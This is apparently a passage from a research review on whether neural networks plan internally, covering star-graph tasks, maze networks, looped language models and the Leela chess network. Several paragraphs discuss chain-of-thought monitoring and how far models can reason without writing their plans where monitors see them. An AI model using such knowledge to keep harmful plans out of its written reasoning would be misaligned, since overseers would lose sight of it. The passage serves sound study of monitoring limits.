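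During next-token training, when a model learns to predict the node after 1, its input already contains the correct path up to 1, so it only has to find the edge leading on from 1 and copy 5. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer. The cheat works for every node except the first. To confirm that the models used it, the researchers started them down a randomly chosen branch. On nearly all the graphs, the models followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the target.

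Once a model has learned the cheat, it can learn to trace the route only from predicting the first node, and that training signal is all or nothing. Suppose tracing the route takes four lookups, and the network could do each in ten plausible ways. Only one of the 10,000 combinations reliably gives the right first node, and a combination with three correct lookups does no better than one with none. Under Bachmann and Nagarajan's assumptions, the time needed to find the right combination grows exponentially with the number of steps.

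When the models learned to write the path backward from the target, even the small ones solved the task. Hiding the correct path during training also helped on some of the easier graphs, where the model learned the nodes nearest the target first. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically* (2025) likewise attributes the failure to optimization under the next-token objective.

Other training objectives avoid it. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports success rates close to 100% for models also trained to predict their own next internal state. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) describes how models trained to predict several tokens at once learn to reason backward from the target. The multi-token result matters for transfer because some large models, such as DeepSeek-V4, are also trained on multi-token prediction.

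### The same task for small and large models

Xu and colleagues changed the task to ask only for the first node, which rules out the Clever Hans cheat because there are no later nodes to copy. They trained a separate copy of each model for every combination of depth (the number of nodes on a branch) and branching factor (2, 3, 4, 5 or 10), so no copy could learn an easy version first and build on it.

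They left out depth 2, where the answer is the node listed next to the target. An induction head could find it with a single lookup, so success would not be evidence of planning. At depth 3, the model has to find the target's neighbour and then that node's other neighbour. So naming the first node takes one fewer lookup than the depth, although Xu and colleagues count depth 3 as three latent steps.

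The researchers trained the tiny transformer, which had eight layers, from scratch on 100,000 graphs. They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and four of Alibaba's open Qwen models, which have 7 to 32 billion parameters. OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so the researchers tested it by prompting, with no examples or with three solved graphs of the same shape. They switched off its reasoning so it could not write out intermediate steps before answering.

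Random guessing does better with fewer branches, so Xu and colleagues converted accuracy into a skill score. With *k* branches,

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

A skill of 0 is no better than guessing, and a skill of 1 is perfect accuracy. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two branches but 0.67 with ten.

A model counts as capable at a given depth if, for at least one of the five branching factors, it gets a score that guessing would match at most once in 100,000 tries. Requiring only one branching factor is lenient, but the threshold is hard for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 to meet because the researchers tested them on only 100 graphs per setting. With ten branches, a model needs 26 right answers, where guessing would give about 10. At depth 6, without examples, GPT-5.4's reported skill of 0.17 corresponds to 25. Its scores were also above zero at all the other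 branching factors, so it was almost certainly doing better than chance at that depth, even though it didn't meet the criterion.

### How deep each model got

| Model | Training graphs per setting | Greatest depth reached | Performance at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny transformer | 100,000 | 3 | Fails with 10 branches |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 | Solves all five branching factors |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 4 | Fails with 2 branches |
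| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 | Solves all five branching factors |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | Succeeds only with 4 or 5 branches |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | Fails with 4 branches |
| GPT-5.4 | None (three examples in the prompt) | 7 | Beats guessing with at least one branching factor |

The tiny transformer's success at depth 3 is consistent with the earlier failure. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that Bachmann and Nagarajan's models failed even on graphs with two branches and a path length of 5. That length includes the source, so it corresponds to depth 4, where the tiny transformer also failed. The tiny transformer had no way to use the Clever Hans cheat, which suggests that the all-or-nothing signal is enough to cause the failure.

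Making the tiny transformer larger did not help. Xu and colleagues tried up to 32 layers, eight attention heads and four times the width, but none of these versions learned depth 4, and some got worse at depth 3. Eight layers should be plenty in principle, since Ma and Sojoudi's construction handles 33 steps of lookahead with that many.

The size of the graph does not explain the limit either. The fine-tuned GPT-4o solved a graph with ten branches of three nodes, which has 31 nodes in all, but failed on one with two branches of six nodes, which has only 13.

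Models that had learned to solve the task at one depth could often go deeper. Qwen 3-32B, fine-tuned only on depth 5, stayed above chance up to depth 8. Xu and colleagues give 8 as the overall limit, but they also report that GPT-4o stayed above chance four steps beyond its training depth of 5, which would be depth 9. Models fine-tuned directly on depths 6, 7 or 8 never did better than guessing. The deeper problems were therefore within what these models could compute, but the models did not learn the method from training on such problems alone.

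Writing out the route removed the limit almost entirely. When trained to list the nodes from the target back to the answer, all four Qwen models learned the task within about 20 updates and were nearly perfect even at depth 20. The tiny transformer also solved most settings. This shows that models can carry out a method they have been taught step by step, but it doesn't show that they would come up with the method themselves.

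The researchers then removed the written steps one at a time during training, so the tiny transformer had to do more of the work internally. It eventually solved depth-6 problems with two branches without any written steps, but still failed beyond depth 3 when there were three or more branches.

### A shared learning curve and signs of backtracking

The tiny transformer first learned a simple heuristic, naming any neighbour of the source, which brought its accuracy up to the level of guessing. Its accuracy then plateaued. In some runs it later jumped to nearly 100%, while in others it never improved and the model went on to memorise its training graphs. The fine-tuned Qwen models showed the same plateau and sudden jump.

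To see what the tiny transformer had learned, Xu and colleagues examined its attention from the last token of the prompt, where it makes its prediction. They measured the share of attention to edges that fell on the branch leading to the target. If attention were spread evenly over *k* branches, this share would be 1/*k*. The models that failed at depth 4 had about that share, 0.34 for three branches and 0.20 for five. The share was substantially higher in the models that solved depth 3 with three or more branches. With four or five branches, the early layers attended to the target and later layers to nodes progressively closer to the source.

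This fits a model that traces the route backward, but the researchers did not intervene on the attention to see whether the answer changed, so the evidence is weaker than that from the swaps by Brinkmann and colleagues. With two branches, the successful model also spread its attention evenly. The researchers suggest it may instead follow one branch and choose the other if the first does not reach the target.

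For the large models, the evidence comes only from their mistakes. When the fine-tuned models failed on deeper graphs, they often named a later node on the correct branch instead of the first. This accounted for 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors. A model that worked backward from the target but stopped too early would make the same mistake.

Xu and colleagues interpret this as a learned strategy that runs out of steps. Qwen 2.5-7B may have learned something simpler, which is to go back exactly two nodes on every graph. It trained only on graphs of depth 3, where that always gives the right answer. The other large models must have learned something more flexible, because they also solved graphs deeper than the ones they trained on. Their errors were less often on the correct branch, and the researchers speculate that these models use several strategies at once.

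### What carried over from the tiny transformer

The tiny transformer was a good guide to how the fine-tuned models would learn. It showed the same plateau at guessing, sudden jump and failure to learn deeper problems from answers alone. Its limit of three also matched that of Qwen 2.5-7B, which has more than 4,000 times as many parameters.

The tiny transformer's trouble with many branches did not carry over. With ten branches, it never even named a neighbour of the source, whereas every fine-tuned language model solved ten branches at depth 3. Its exact depth limit did not carry over either. Xu and colleagues emphasise that going from the tiny transformer to GPT-4o added only two steps. But with examples in the prompt, GPT-4o reached depth 4 and GPT-5.4 reached depth 7, a considerable gain between two models from the same company. GPT-5.4's score also fell gradually, from 0.82 at depth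 5 to 0.63 at depth 6, whereas the fine-tuned models' scores collapsed suddenly.

It is also unclear whether the same method carried over. Nobody inspected the attention of the Qwen models in this study, although their weights are public. Activation patching could show whether the models trace the route back node by node.

### How firm the ceiling is

A fixed limit on depth would not explain the uneven results in the table. At depth 5, Qwen 3-32B was almost perfect with four and five branches but guessed with two and three. GPT-4o solved the task with five branches at that depth but failed with four. Fewer branches should not make the task harder, so whether a model learns the method in a given training run probably depends partly on luck, as it did for the small models of Saparov and colleagues. Repeating the runs at depth 6 might therefore produce some successes.

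The fine-tuned Qwen models also had much less time to find it. They saw each training graph once, while the tiny transformer went through its training set 500 times. If learning comes in a sudden jump, a short run can end before the jump. Xu and colleagues think more data would not help much, because the change from perfect performance to guessing is so abrupt and because more data did not raise the limit in the open models. But we would also expect an abrupt change if some runs make the jump in time and others do not.

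The researchers treat GPT-5.4's seven steps as a lower bound because they could only prompt it, and fine-tuning worked at least as well as prompting in every model where they could try both. GPT-4o gained one step from fine-tuning, but nobody knows how much GPT-5.4 would gain. Stronger models have also appeared since, and we can't tell from the paper's data whether they have the same limit.

The largest doubt concerns the training conditions. Xu and colleagues defend their use of artificial star graphs on the ground that the graphs contain no shortcuts. They argue that if models cannot discover a method on such a clean problem, the failure is informative about learning from final answers in general. But they trained each model on a single depth, whereas real training data often mixes easy and hard cases. Saparov and colleagues trained a small transformer on such a mixture, and it learned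 look-aheads far longer than three. Text is full of problems that take one or two steps, and a language model could build on those. The limit for models trained on a single depth is therefore a poor guide to what pretraining can produce. GPT-5.4's result is less open to this objection, because it reflects whatever the model picked up from all its earlier training.

Xu and colleagues apply their findings to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read a model's written reasoning to catch harmful plans. They argue that if models cannot plan far ahead in their activations, they have to write complex plans down, where a monitor can read them. In the main text, they make this conditional on similar limits holding for other kinds of reasoning. In an appendix, they go further and say that their work confirms the need for written reasoning. The evidence supports only the conditional version.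 Short plans can also be harmful, and some may need only five or seven steps.

### Reasoning without written steps on other tasks

How many steps a model can reason through without writing them out also depends on where the facts come from, so a single number for latent reasoning depth would be incomplete. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on invented facts, failed questions that required combining two of them, but could succeed when one of the two facts was real and learned in pretraining. In a star graph, all the facts are in the prompt, and GPT-4o could chain several of them.

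GPT-5.4 also did worse without written reasoning in Jiang and Zhai's *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026). They gave it shuffled statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" about 4 to 1,024 people and asked about the two at the ends of the line. It answered 77.1% of the questions correctly with reasoning off and 97.7% at the low reasoning setting, where it used about 1,000 reasoning tokens per question. Guessing would give 50%. The task cannot show how many steps GPT-5.4 takes internally because, as Jiang and Zhai point out, it has a shortcut. The person at the front is never behind anyone, so a single statement about that person is enough to answer the question.

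Training a model to reason in writing may do little for its unwritten reasoning. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) compares models that answer in a single forward pass, some built on language models trained to reason. On items from real tasks, the reasoning-trained versions did no better than their counterparts. The smaller pair scored 87.2% and 87.4%, and both models in the larger pair scored 90.1%. Most errors were on items for which another model needed written reasoning. In these models, reinforcement learning on written plans apparently did not also strengthen planning in activations, though the items were not designed to measure planning.

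Writing out its reasoning does not guarantee that a model plans well either. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) let four models reason about the 8-puzzle, where the player slides numbered tiles into order on a 3×3 board. The best model, GPT-5-Thinking, solved 30% of 50 puzzles on its first attempt. Unlike the Qwen models at depth 20, these models had not been trained on a method for the task.

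In a more recent experiment, training on a mix of easy and hard problems did not remove the limit. *SanSi* (2026) reports results for Qwen3.5-4B, trained to answer in one pass on problems of up to eight dependent steps. In one task, each person in a chain claims that another lies or tells the truth, and the model must work out whether the last one is truthful. In the other, it must track objects as they are swapped. Qwen3.5-4B stayed above 75% accuracy only up to three steps on both tasks. On the first task, a smaller model that could run its layers four times reached eleven steps.

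## Recurrence, from maze networks to looped language models

The best evidence of planning in a toy setting comes from the Sokoban agent. It uses the same weights repeatedly, so the weights that extend a route by one square can extend it again at the next tick. A standard transformer has to store each repetition of a step in a different layer, so a language model may be unable to learn this kind of procedure even if it would benefit from it.

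### What fixed depth makes harder

Fixed depth limits how many steps a model can take in sequence, but Ma and Sojoudi's construction suggests that this limit is high for path-finding. Learning the steps is the bigger problem. Suppose the training mazes need at most three steps. A network that reuses its weights learns the step once and can apply it a fourth time in a longer maze. A network with distinct layers would need its fourth layer to learn the step too, but training on these mazes never requires that. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) make this point in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* about standard networks, whose layers have specialised behaviours that the network cannot repeat to reason for longer.

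The layers of a language model may be less specialised than this suggests. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that the first and last layers differ noticeably from the rest, while the middle ones are interchangeable. Interchangeable layers may well carry out similar steps. A fixed-depth network also formed readable plans in Sokoban. Fixed depth therefore makes a planning procedure harder to learn and extend, but does not rule one out.

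### Writing as a form of recurrence

One reply to the objection is that a language model becomes recurrent when it writes, because the same layers run again for every token and each token becomes input to the next pass. This reply is right for written plans. In the star-graph experiments, the Qwen models learned to write out routes far longer than any they could trace without writing.

Whether writing also helps latent planning depends on what one pass makes available to the next. The most obvious thing is the sampled token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 150,000 conveys at most

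$$\log_2 150{,}000 \approx 17.2 \text{ bits}$$

By comparison, the Sokoban agent's hidden state contains 9,600 numbers, 96 for each of the 100 squares. Seventeen bits are plenty for one step of a written route. But the agent extends several routes at every tick, which a language model would have to write out one after another. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, object that this forces a model to write down its thinking even when it only needs to refine an internal representation.

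The model also keeps a cache of the keys and values that its attention layers computed for earlier tokens. The cache holds far more than 17 bits, but each layer can read only the entries computed at that layer. Suppose layer 30 of a 40-layer model works out part of a plan while processing one token. Later tokens can use the result only from layer 31 upward, so they have ten layers left to extend it. The last layer's output reaches later tokens only through the sampled token. So however many tokens the model processes, no chain of computation can be longer than 40 layers unless it passes through the text. The cache can preserve a plan, but it doesn't provide more rounds of revision as extra ticks do.

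Looping a model's layers adds depth without adding text. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) contrasts this with chain of thought, which lengthens the context but leaves the depth per token fixed.

### Training on small mazes and running on large ones

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether a network can learn a step on small problems and repeat it on larger ones. They trained convolutional networks on 50,000 images of 9×9 mazes and tested them on 13×13 mazes. The network had to mark the shortest route, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly. The recurrent version repeated a single block of four layers, while the comparison network had separate weights at every depth.

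When both networks used 44 layers of computation, the recurrent network solved 29.7% of the larger mazes and the comparison network solved 22.5%, so sharing weights helped modestly. Running the recurrent network longer helped more. Networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes, and over 70% when run for five more iterations.

Many more iterations made such networks worse, a problem that Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call overthinking. They made two changes to prevent it. First, they supplied the maze again at every iteration. If *x* is the maze and *φ<sub>k</sub>* the network's internal state after *k* iterations, the repeated block *r* computes

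$$\phi_k = r(\phi_{k-1}, x)$$

Second, they often started training from a partly solved maze. They ran the network for a random number of iterations, then trained it only on the improvement it made in the next few. The network had no information about how many iterations had passed, so it had to learn a step that would be useful at any point.

With both changes, networks trained on 9×9 mazes solved 97% of 59×59 mazes on average. Without the second change they solved 83%, and without the first they failed completely. On 100 mazes of size 201×201, the networks with both changes solved 74 and got a single pixel wrong in another 20.

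The networks could also recover from interference. Bansal and colleagues ran one for 50 iterations on maze B, then put its internal state into a run on maze A. The network gradually replaced the solution to B with the solution to A. The Sokoban agent similarly replaced poor plans that researchers had imposed on it.

In a preliminary experiment, the team also penalised slow solutions. The resulting networks solved 93.8% of 33×33 mazes but none of the 59×59 ones. If these networks search, this result fits Hubinger and colleagues' prediction that such a penalty would discourage search.

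### Which algorithm the maze networks learned

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, varied the mazes in ways other than size. They tested a network from Bansal and colleagues and a similar one designed to settle into a stable state. With 3,000 iterations, the first network solved every test maze up to 99×99. But its training mazes all lacked loops and started in a dead end.

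When the start could have several open neighbours, as in the ring maze, the first network's accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, while the second network's fell only to 94%. Loops in the maze lowered accuracy more, and extra iterations did not restore it.

The first network's failures on mazes with loops show that it behaves much like dead-end filling. Its output matched that of dead-end filling on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes, including many that dead-end filling gets wrong. In the ring maze without its wall, every cell has two open neighbours, so there is no dead end to fill and the whole ring stays marked, whereas a network that compared routes would pick one route. Unlike dead-end filling, though, the network has trouble with starts that have several neighbours.

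Running longer on larger mazes is therefore good evidence that a network has learned a repeatable procedure, but weak evidence that it has learned to search. Knutson and colleagues suggest that the failures may be goal misgeneralization. In a maze without loops, marking the shortest route gives the same picture as marking everything outside the dead ends, so training could not distinguish the two.

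The researchers then trained new networks on mazes with some loops. Removing each wall with a 1% probability greatly improved overall accuracy. But with more loops, the networks became worse at solving mazes larger than those in training, and the researchers could no longer match their behaviour to any known algorithm. This is a more serious problem for transfer than the failures, because the clearest algorithm appeared with the narrowest training data, and text is far more varied than mazes with a few missing walls.

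### Language models with a loop

Huginn, by Geiping and colleagues, applies the maze networks' design to text. It has 3.5 billion parameters and trained on about 800 billion tokens, with a heavy emphasis on code and mathematics. Two layers read the input, a block of four layers runs repeatedly, and two more layers produce the next token. With 32 iterations, its eight distinct layers do the work of 132:

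$$2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132$$

As in the maze networks, the block receives the input again at every iteration. It starts from random numbers. The number of iterations varied during training and averaged 32.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Huginn solved none with one iteration and 34.8% with 32, writing out its reasoning in both cases. On SciQ, which mostly tests scientific facts, its score rose from 47.1% to 93.5%. These comparisons exaggerate the benefit of more iterations because Huginn rarely trained with so few as one. Geiping and colleagues also trained a version that always passed through the block once. After 180 billion tokens, it solved 1.8% of the maths problems and the looped version solved 9.0%. But the single-pass version was only eight layers deep, so the difference could come from depth alone and not from reusing weights.

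Huginn benefits from more iterations when its prompt contains more solved examples. On a set of hard science questions, its accuracy stopped improving after 8 to 12 iterations with no examples, about 20 with one example, and 32 with 25 to 50 examples. Huginn apparently used the extra iterations to process the additional examples.

A loop can also relax the limit on what later tokens can read. Every iteration uses the same weights to produce keys and values, so cached results from different iterations are compatible. In one test, Geiping and colleagues let later iterations overwrite the cache entries of earlier ones. A new token's first iterations could then read results from near the end of the loop for earlier tokens, and scores on a conversation benchmark did not fall. They also started each token from the previous token's final state, much as the Sokoban agent carries memory between moves.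 This saved only one or two iterations per token, so it is at most weak evidence that the state contained a reusable plan.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes the Ouro models, which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Their developers began training with eight loop iterations and then reduced the number to four. Unlike Huginn, Ouro receives the prompt only once, at the start of the loop.

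*Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) reports that the larger Ouro scored 26.7% on a 2026 mathematics competition after reinforcement learning that also rewarded its intermediate states. Qwen3-4B, a non-looped model with more parameters, scored 3.3% after a different form of reinforcement learning. The two models also differ in pretraining, and Ouro used about four times as much computation per token as its parameter count would suggest. The result shows that a looped model can perform well for its size, but it doesn't isolate the loop's contribution.

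### What happens inside the loop

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) followed the activations of four looped models through up to 128 iterations. In one model, Ouro, the activations never settled. In the other three, including Huginn, they usually approached a fixed point, a state that another run through the block leaves unchanged. Each layer in the block approached its own fixed point, so the activations moved through the same cycle at every iteration. Geiping and colleagues had reported tokens whose states kept circling or drifting in one direction, but Blayney and colleagues found this to be rare.

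Blayney and colleagues also studied the stages of processing in an ordinary transformer. The early layers mix information between tokens, later layers build representations that are useful for answering questions, and the final layers refine the prediction of the next token. In most of the looped models, each iteration repeated stages found in comparable ordinary models. Huginn's pattern of mixing matched that of no ordinary model they knew of, though its internal representations became markedly more useful over roughly the first ten iterations.

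Repeated stages are compatible with planning, since the Sokoban agent also performs the same operations at every tick while its plan changes. Fixed points are also inconclusive, because a finished plan would produce one, but so would a next-word guess that needs no further work. A network can also solve a problem without reaching a fixed point. In the maze network that Knutson and colleagues studied, the internal state usually ended up alternating between two points, even when the answer was correct.

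Knowing when the model's answer changes is more useful. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) recorded the most likely next token after every iteration in eight models. In six of them, including all four Ouro models, the top choice for 76–89% of answer tokens was already final after the first iteration. Later iterations mostly adjusted the probabilities around that choice. In Huginn, about a third of answer tokens were settled after one iteration, and settling 90% took 8 to 11 of the 16 iterations.

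More iterations did not always help, either. When the models predicted the next token of the prompt, where the correct answer is known, the base Ouro models did best at the third or fourth iteration and then got worse. The versions tuned for reasoning generally did best at the first or second. Huginn's accuracy rose from 45.4% to 62.0%, with nearly all of the gain in the first ten iterations.

Harder problems barely changed these results. Between the easiest and hardest of five levels of maths problems, the average number of changes in the leading token differed by less than 0.08 per token. The only exception was Huginn on simple arithmetic, where the number rose from 1.3 to 1.7 as the operands grew from one digit to three.

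### Comparison with a toy planner

In a toy planner, more computation improves the plan and helps most on harder problems. The Sokoban agent's decoded plans became more accurate with additional ticks, and the maze networks needed far more iterations for large mazes than for small ones. Ouro shows neither pattern in these measurements. Huginn comes closer because it decides gradually and uses extra iterations for longer prompts, but none of its reported behavior requires a plan.

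These measurements could also miss a plan. The models wrote out their solutions, so a harder problem may have led to more text without making the typical token harder. Averaging over all tokens would also hide a few tokens at which the model chose its approach. More importantly, the next token can be settled while a plan for later ones is still improving, just as the Sokoban agent may be sure of its next step before it has worked out the rest of the route. Testing for this would require decoding later steps after each iteration and then altering them. Neither Blayney and colleagues nor Olszowiec and colleagues did so, though the latter cite an earlier study of Huginn that found no clear chain of thought in its activations.

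Looping can still extend the reasoning a model does without writing it down, as it did for the small looped model in the *SanSi* experiments. With suitable training, a loop may therefore provide the repeated step that is hard to learn in a model of fixed depth.

Some of the benefit of a loop may remain after the loop is removed. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad trained language models whose last part repeatedly refines an initial prediction until it stops changing. During training, the initial prediction moved closer to the final one, and the researchers could then remove the refinement with little loss. So a fixed stack of layers can learn to produce much of what repetition would have, at least in ordinary next-token prediction. This may not extend to a maze that needs thousands of iterations.

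Each loop iteration also adds to the delay before a token appears, and the standard cache grows in proportion to the number of iterations, according to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026). Olszowiec and colleagues put the looped language models that research groups have released at 1 to 3.5 billion parameters, far below the size of a frontier model. DeepSeek-V4 has fixed depth, so the original objection applies to it. Outsiders can't tell whether the objection applies to a model whose developer keeps the architecture secret. This matters for monitoring because Xu and colleagues' argument that models must write down complex plans assumes a limit on unwritten reasoning, and looping could raise that limit.

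## Chess and Go networks as intermediate evidence

The policy network in Leela, the open-source chess program introduced earlier, has no loop. It proposes moves by passing each position once through 15 distinct layers, so it has fixed depth like a standard language model. Jenner and colleagues nevertheless found look-ahead in it, though nobody had built it for that purpose.

### Between puzzles and language

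Leela's network is a transformer with 109 million parameters, about 85 times as many as the Sokoban agent and roughly as many as the smallest GPT-2. It treats each of the board's 64 squares much as a language model treats a token. Its developers built it to win games, and no single simple procedure plays chess well. Without a search program, versions of the network have earned Lichess ratings from about 2,100 to over 2,600, far above those of most amateurs. Chess puzzles have a known best line, so researchers can check whether the network represents the right future moves.

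Leela's task is still much more structured than language. The network receives the whole board at once, along with a code for each square that lists the squares some piece could reach from there in one move. It scores each move using only the activations at the piece's starting and landing squares. Researchers therefore have an obvious place to look for a future move, which they don't have in text.

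The training signal is the most important difference. An earlier Leela network played the training games with Monte Carlo tree search switched on. This search explores possible continuations and visits the promising ones more often. The policy network then learns to reproduce the share of visits that each move received. If *N(m)* is the number of visits to move *m*, the target probability is

$$\pi(m) = \frac{N(m)}{\sum_{m'} N(m')}$$

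If 600 of the search's 800 visits go to a knight sacrifice, the network should give the sacrifice a probability of 0.75.

Ordinary text, by contrast, mixes the conclusions people reached by thinking ahead with everything else they write. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* suggests a closer parallel in reasoning models, because reinforcement learning on checkable answers trains a language model on its own successful chains of thought. The parallel is incomplete because a chain of thought includes the intermediate steps, which the model can learn to write out, whereas Leela gets only the result of the search and has to reach it in a single pass.

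### One puzzle in detail

In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, where a black pawn has to capture it. White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third. Giving up the knight makes sense only because the rook can then deliver checkmate.

To find such puzzles, they started with 900,000 from Lichess and filtered them with a much weaker chess network of 390,000 parameters. If the weak network gave any of the winning side's moves a probability above 10%, they discarded the puzzle as too easy. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50%, since a network that fails a puzzle may be looking ahead along another line that nobody could identify. Finally, the weak network had to give the opponent's reply a fairly high probability, so that there was only one line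 of play to look for. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%.

For activation patching, the researchers generated a few hundred variants of each puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. For each puzzle, they chose a variant in which Leela gave the winning move a probability below 10% while the weak network's output hardly changed. The change should then matter to a player who calculates, but not to one who relies on simple rules. In the knight puzzle, the altered square was h6.

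They then patched activations from the variant into Leela's run on the original position, one square and one layer at a time. In the early layers, h6 mattered most because only that square differed between the two inputs. In the late layers, g6 mattered most because the network computes the score of the knight's move partly from that square. In the middle layers, the most important square was h4, where the rook would land two turns later.

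To compare effects across puzzles, the researchers converted the probability *p* of the correct move into log odds:

$$\text{log odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. As a control, the researchers recorded the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the two target squares. These maxima averaged 0.55, which would take a move from 50% to 37%. The control is demanding because it uses the most influential of the 61 squares in each puzzle, but the third move's target square still had a much larger effect.

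Information about h4 has to reach g6 before it can influence the knight's move. Leela has 360 attention heads, and patching their outputs one at a time showed that one in layer 12 (L12H12) mattered far more than the rest. Like every head, it assigns a weight to each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of squares. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight was the one that carries information from the third move's target to the first move's target, or "backward in time", as Jenner and colleagues put it. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

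Other heads seem to work out what a future move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose attention follows knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. If the third move was a rook move, for example, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land, except back to its starting square. The network could then still represent the move but not its consequences. In puzzles with further moves to come, this kind of intervention lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

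Finally, the researchers trained a probe to find the third move's target square, given the first move's. The probe copies the way an attention head compares a key with a query:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\, h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

Here *t<sub>1</sub>* and *t<sub>3</sub>* are the two target squares, *h<sub>y</sub>* is the activation at square *y*, and *U*, *V* and *c* are learned parameters. For the knight puzzle, the probe compares every square with g6 and should give h4 the highest score. On held-out puzzles, it was right 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself.

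### How strong the case for look-ahead is

The probe and the interventions make up for each other's weaknesses. Jenner told Filan in episode 38.3 of the AXRP podcast that the interventions need some interpretation before they count as evidence of look-ahead, and that he would have worried about any claim that rested on the probe alone.

The evidence is weaker than that for the Sokoban agent, which often followed a new route when researchers changed the encoded one. Jenner said that subtracting the probe's vector from Leela's activations often spoiled its play, but unrelated changes could do as much damage. His team had no result in which adding a vector made Leela play a different move. The experiments therefore show that Leela needs information about the third move, but not that changing the encoded plan changes its play to match.

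The effects were also uneven. Jenner described them as large where they appeared, but absent in some puzzles even after filtering. In 83% of the filtered puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were generally much weaker in the remaining 17%, where removing the single weight in L12H12 did less than removing the other 4,095, so that head may be specialised for sacrifices.

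Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. When Filan asked about positions where the methods find nothing, Jenner guessed that some look-ahead always happens, because a network probably has difficulty switching a circuit off completely. He thought heuristics may already settle the answer in easy positions, so removing the look-ahead would change nothing.

### Longer lines and alternative lines

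Cruz extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves, using the same network and adding 2,200 longer puzzles. The seventh move is the player's fourth, after three replies by the opponent. Probes were less accurate for moves further ahead. Their accuracy for the seventh move was low, though still better than on a random network, and Cruz considers this distance near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

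How much a future move matters depends on the moves just before it. Cruz labelled each puzzle by its target squares, giving moves that land on the same square the same digit. The knight puzzle is a 112, because the first two moves land on g6 and the third lands elsewhere. Patching had the strongest effect on a future move when the two moves before it shared a square, as in the knight puzzle. It had a moderate effect when all three squares differed, and a weak one when the player was capturing the piece that had just moved. This ordering held for moves one to three, three to five and five to seven.

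This regularity suggests that Leela has learned something more reusable than a separate rule for each distance. But L12H12 appears to carry information to the first move's square from both the third and fifth moves' squares within one layer, so the reuse doesn't look like a chain of steps. Brinkmann and colleagues' tree-climbing transformer, by contrast, used a new layer for each step back from the goal. Leela's heads also specialize by type of position, with L12H12 mattering more when the line ends in checkmate and another head, L12H17, mattering more when it doesn't.

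Patching did not show in either study that the opponent's future moves mattered when they landed on squares that no other move in the sequence used, although Cruz's probes could decode those moves. Jenner and colleagues offer two explanations. The replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to need much processing, or hiding the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look worse. This gap in the evidence matters for any claim that Leela simulates the game, because a procedure that ignored good replies would play chess poorly.

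Cruz's most important experiment for the question of search used 609 positions with two good first moves, A and B, each of which Leela chose about half the time. Patching the square of the third move in the line starting with B often made Leela more likely to play A, and patching the corresponding square in A's line often made it more likely to play B. L12H12 seemed to carry information back along each line separately.

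This shows that Leela can represent the continuations of two candidate moves in a single pass, and that each continuation supports its own first move. It is weaker evidence that Leela compares them. Move probabilities sum to one, so anything that lowers the score of B raises the probability of A. The comparison may take place only at the output, where the network compares all legal moves. Scoring two lines separately and then ranking them would still fit the definition of learned search used here, in a crude form like the Sokoban agent's. Cruz, however, says that the experiments cannot settle whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

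Jenner told Filan about an informal test of a similar idea. In a few positions, two different first moves both led to checkmate. Interfering with one of them left Leela's estimate of its winning chances high, but interfering with both lowered it by more than the sum of the separate effects. We would expect this if the network represented that either move was enough to win. The team did not find a way to run the test on many puzzles and never published the result.

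### Solutions that the last layers discard

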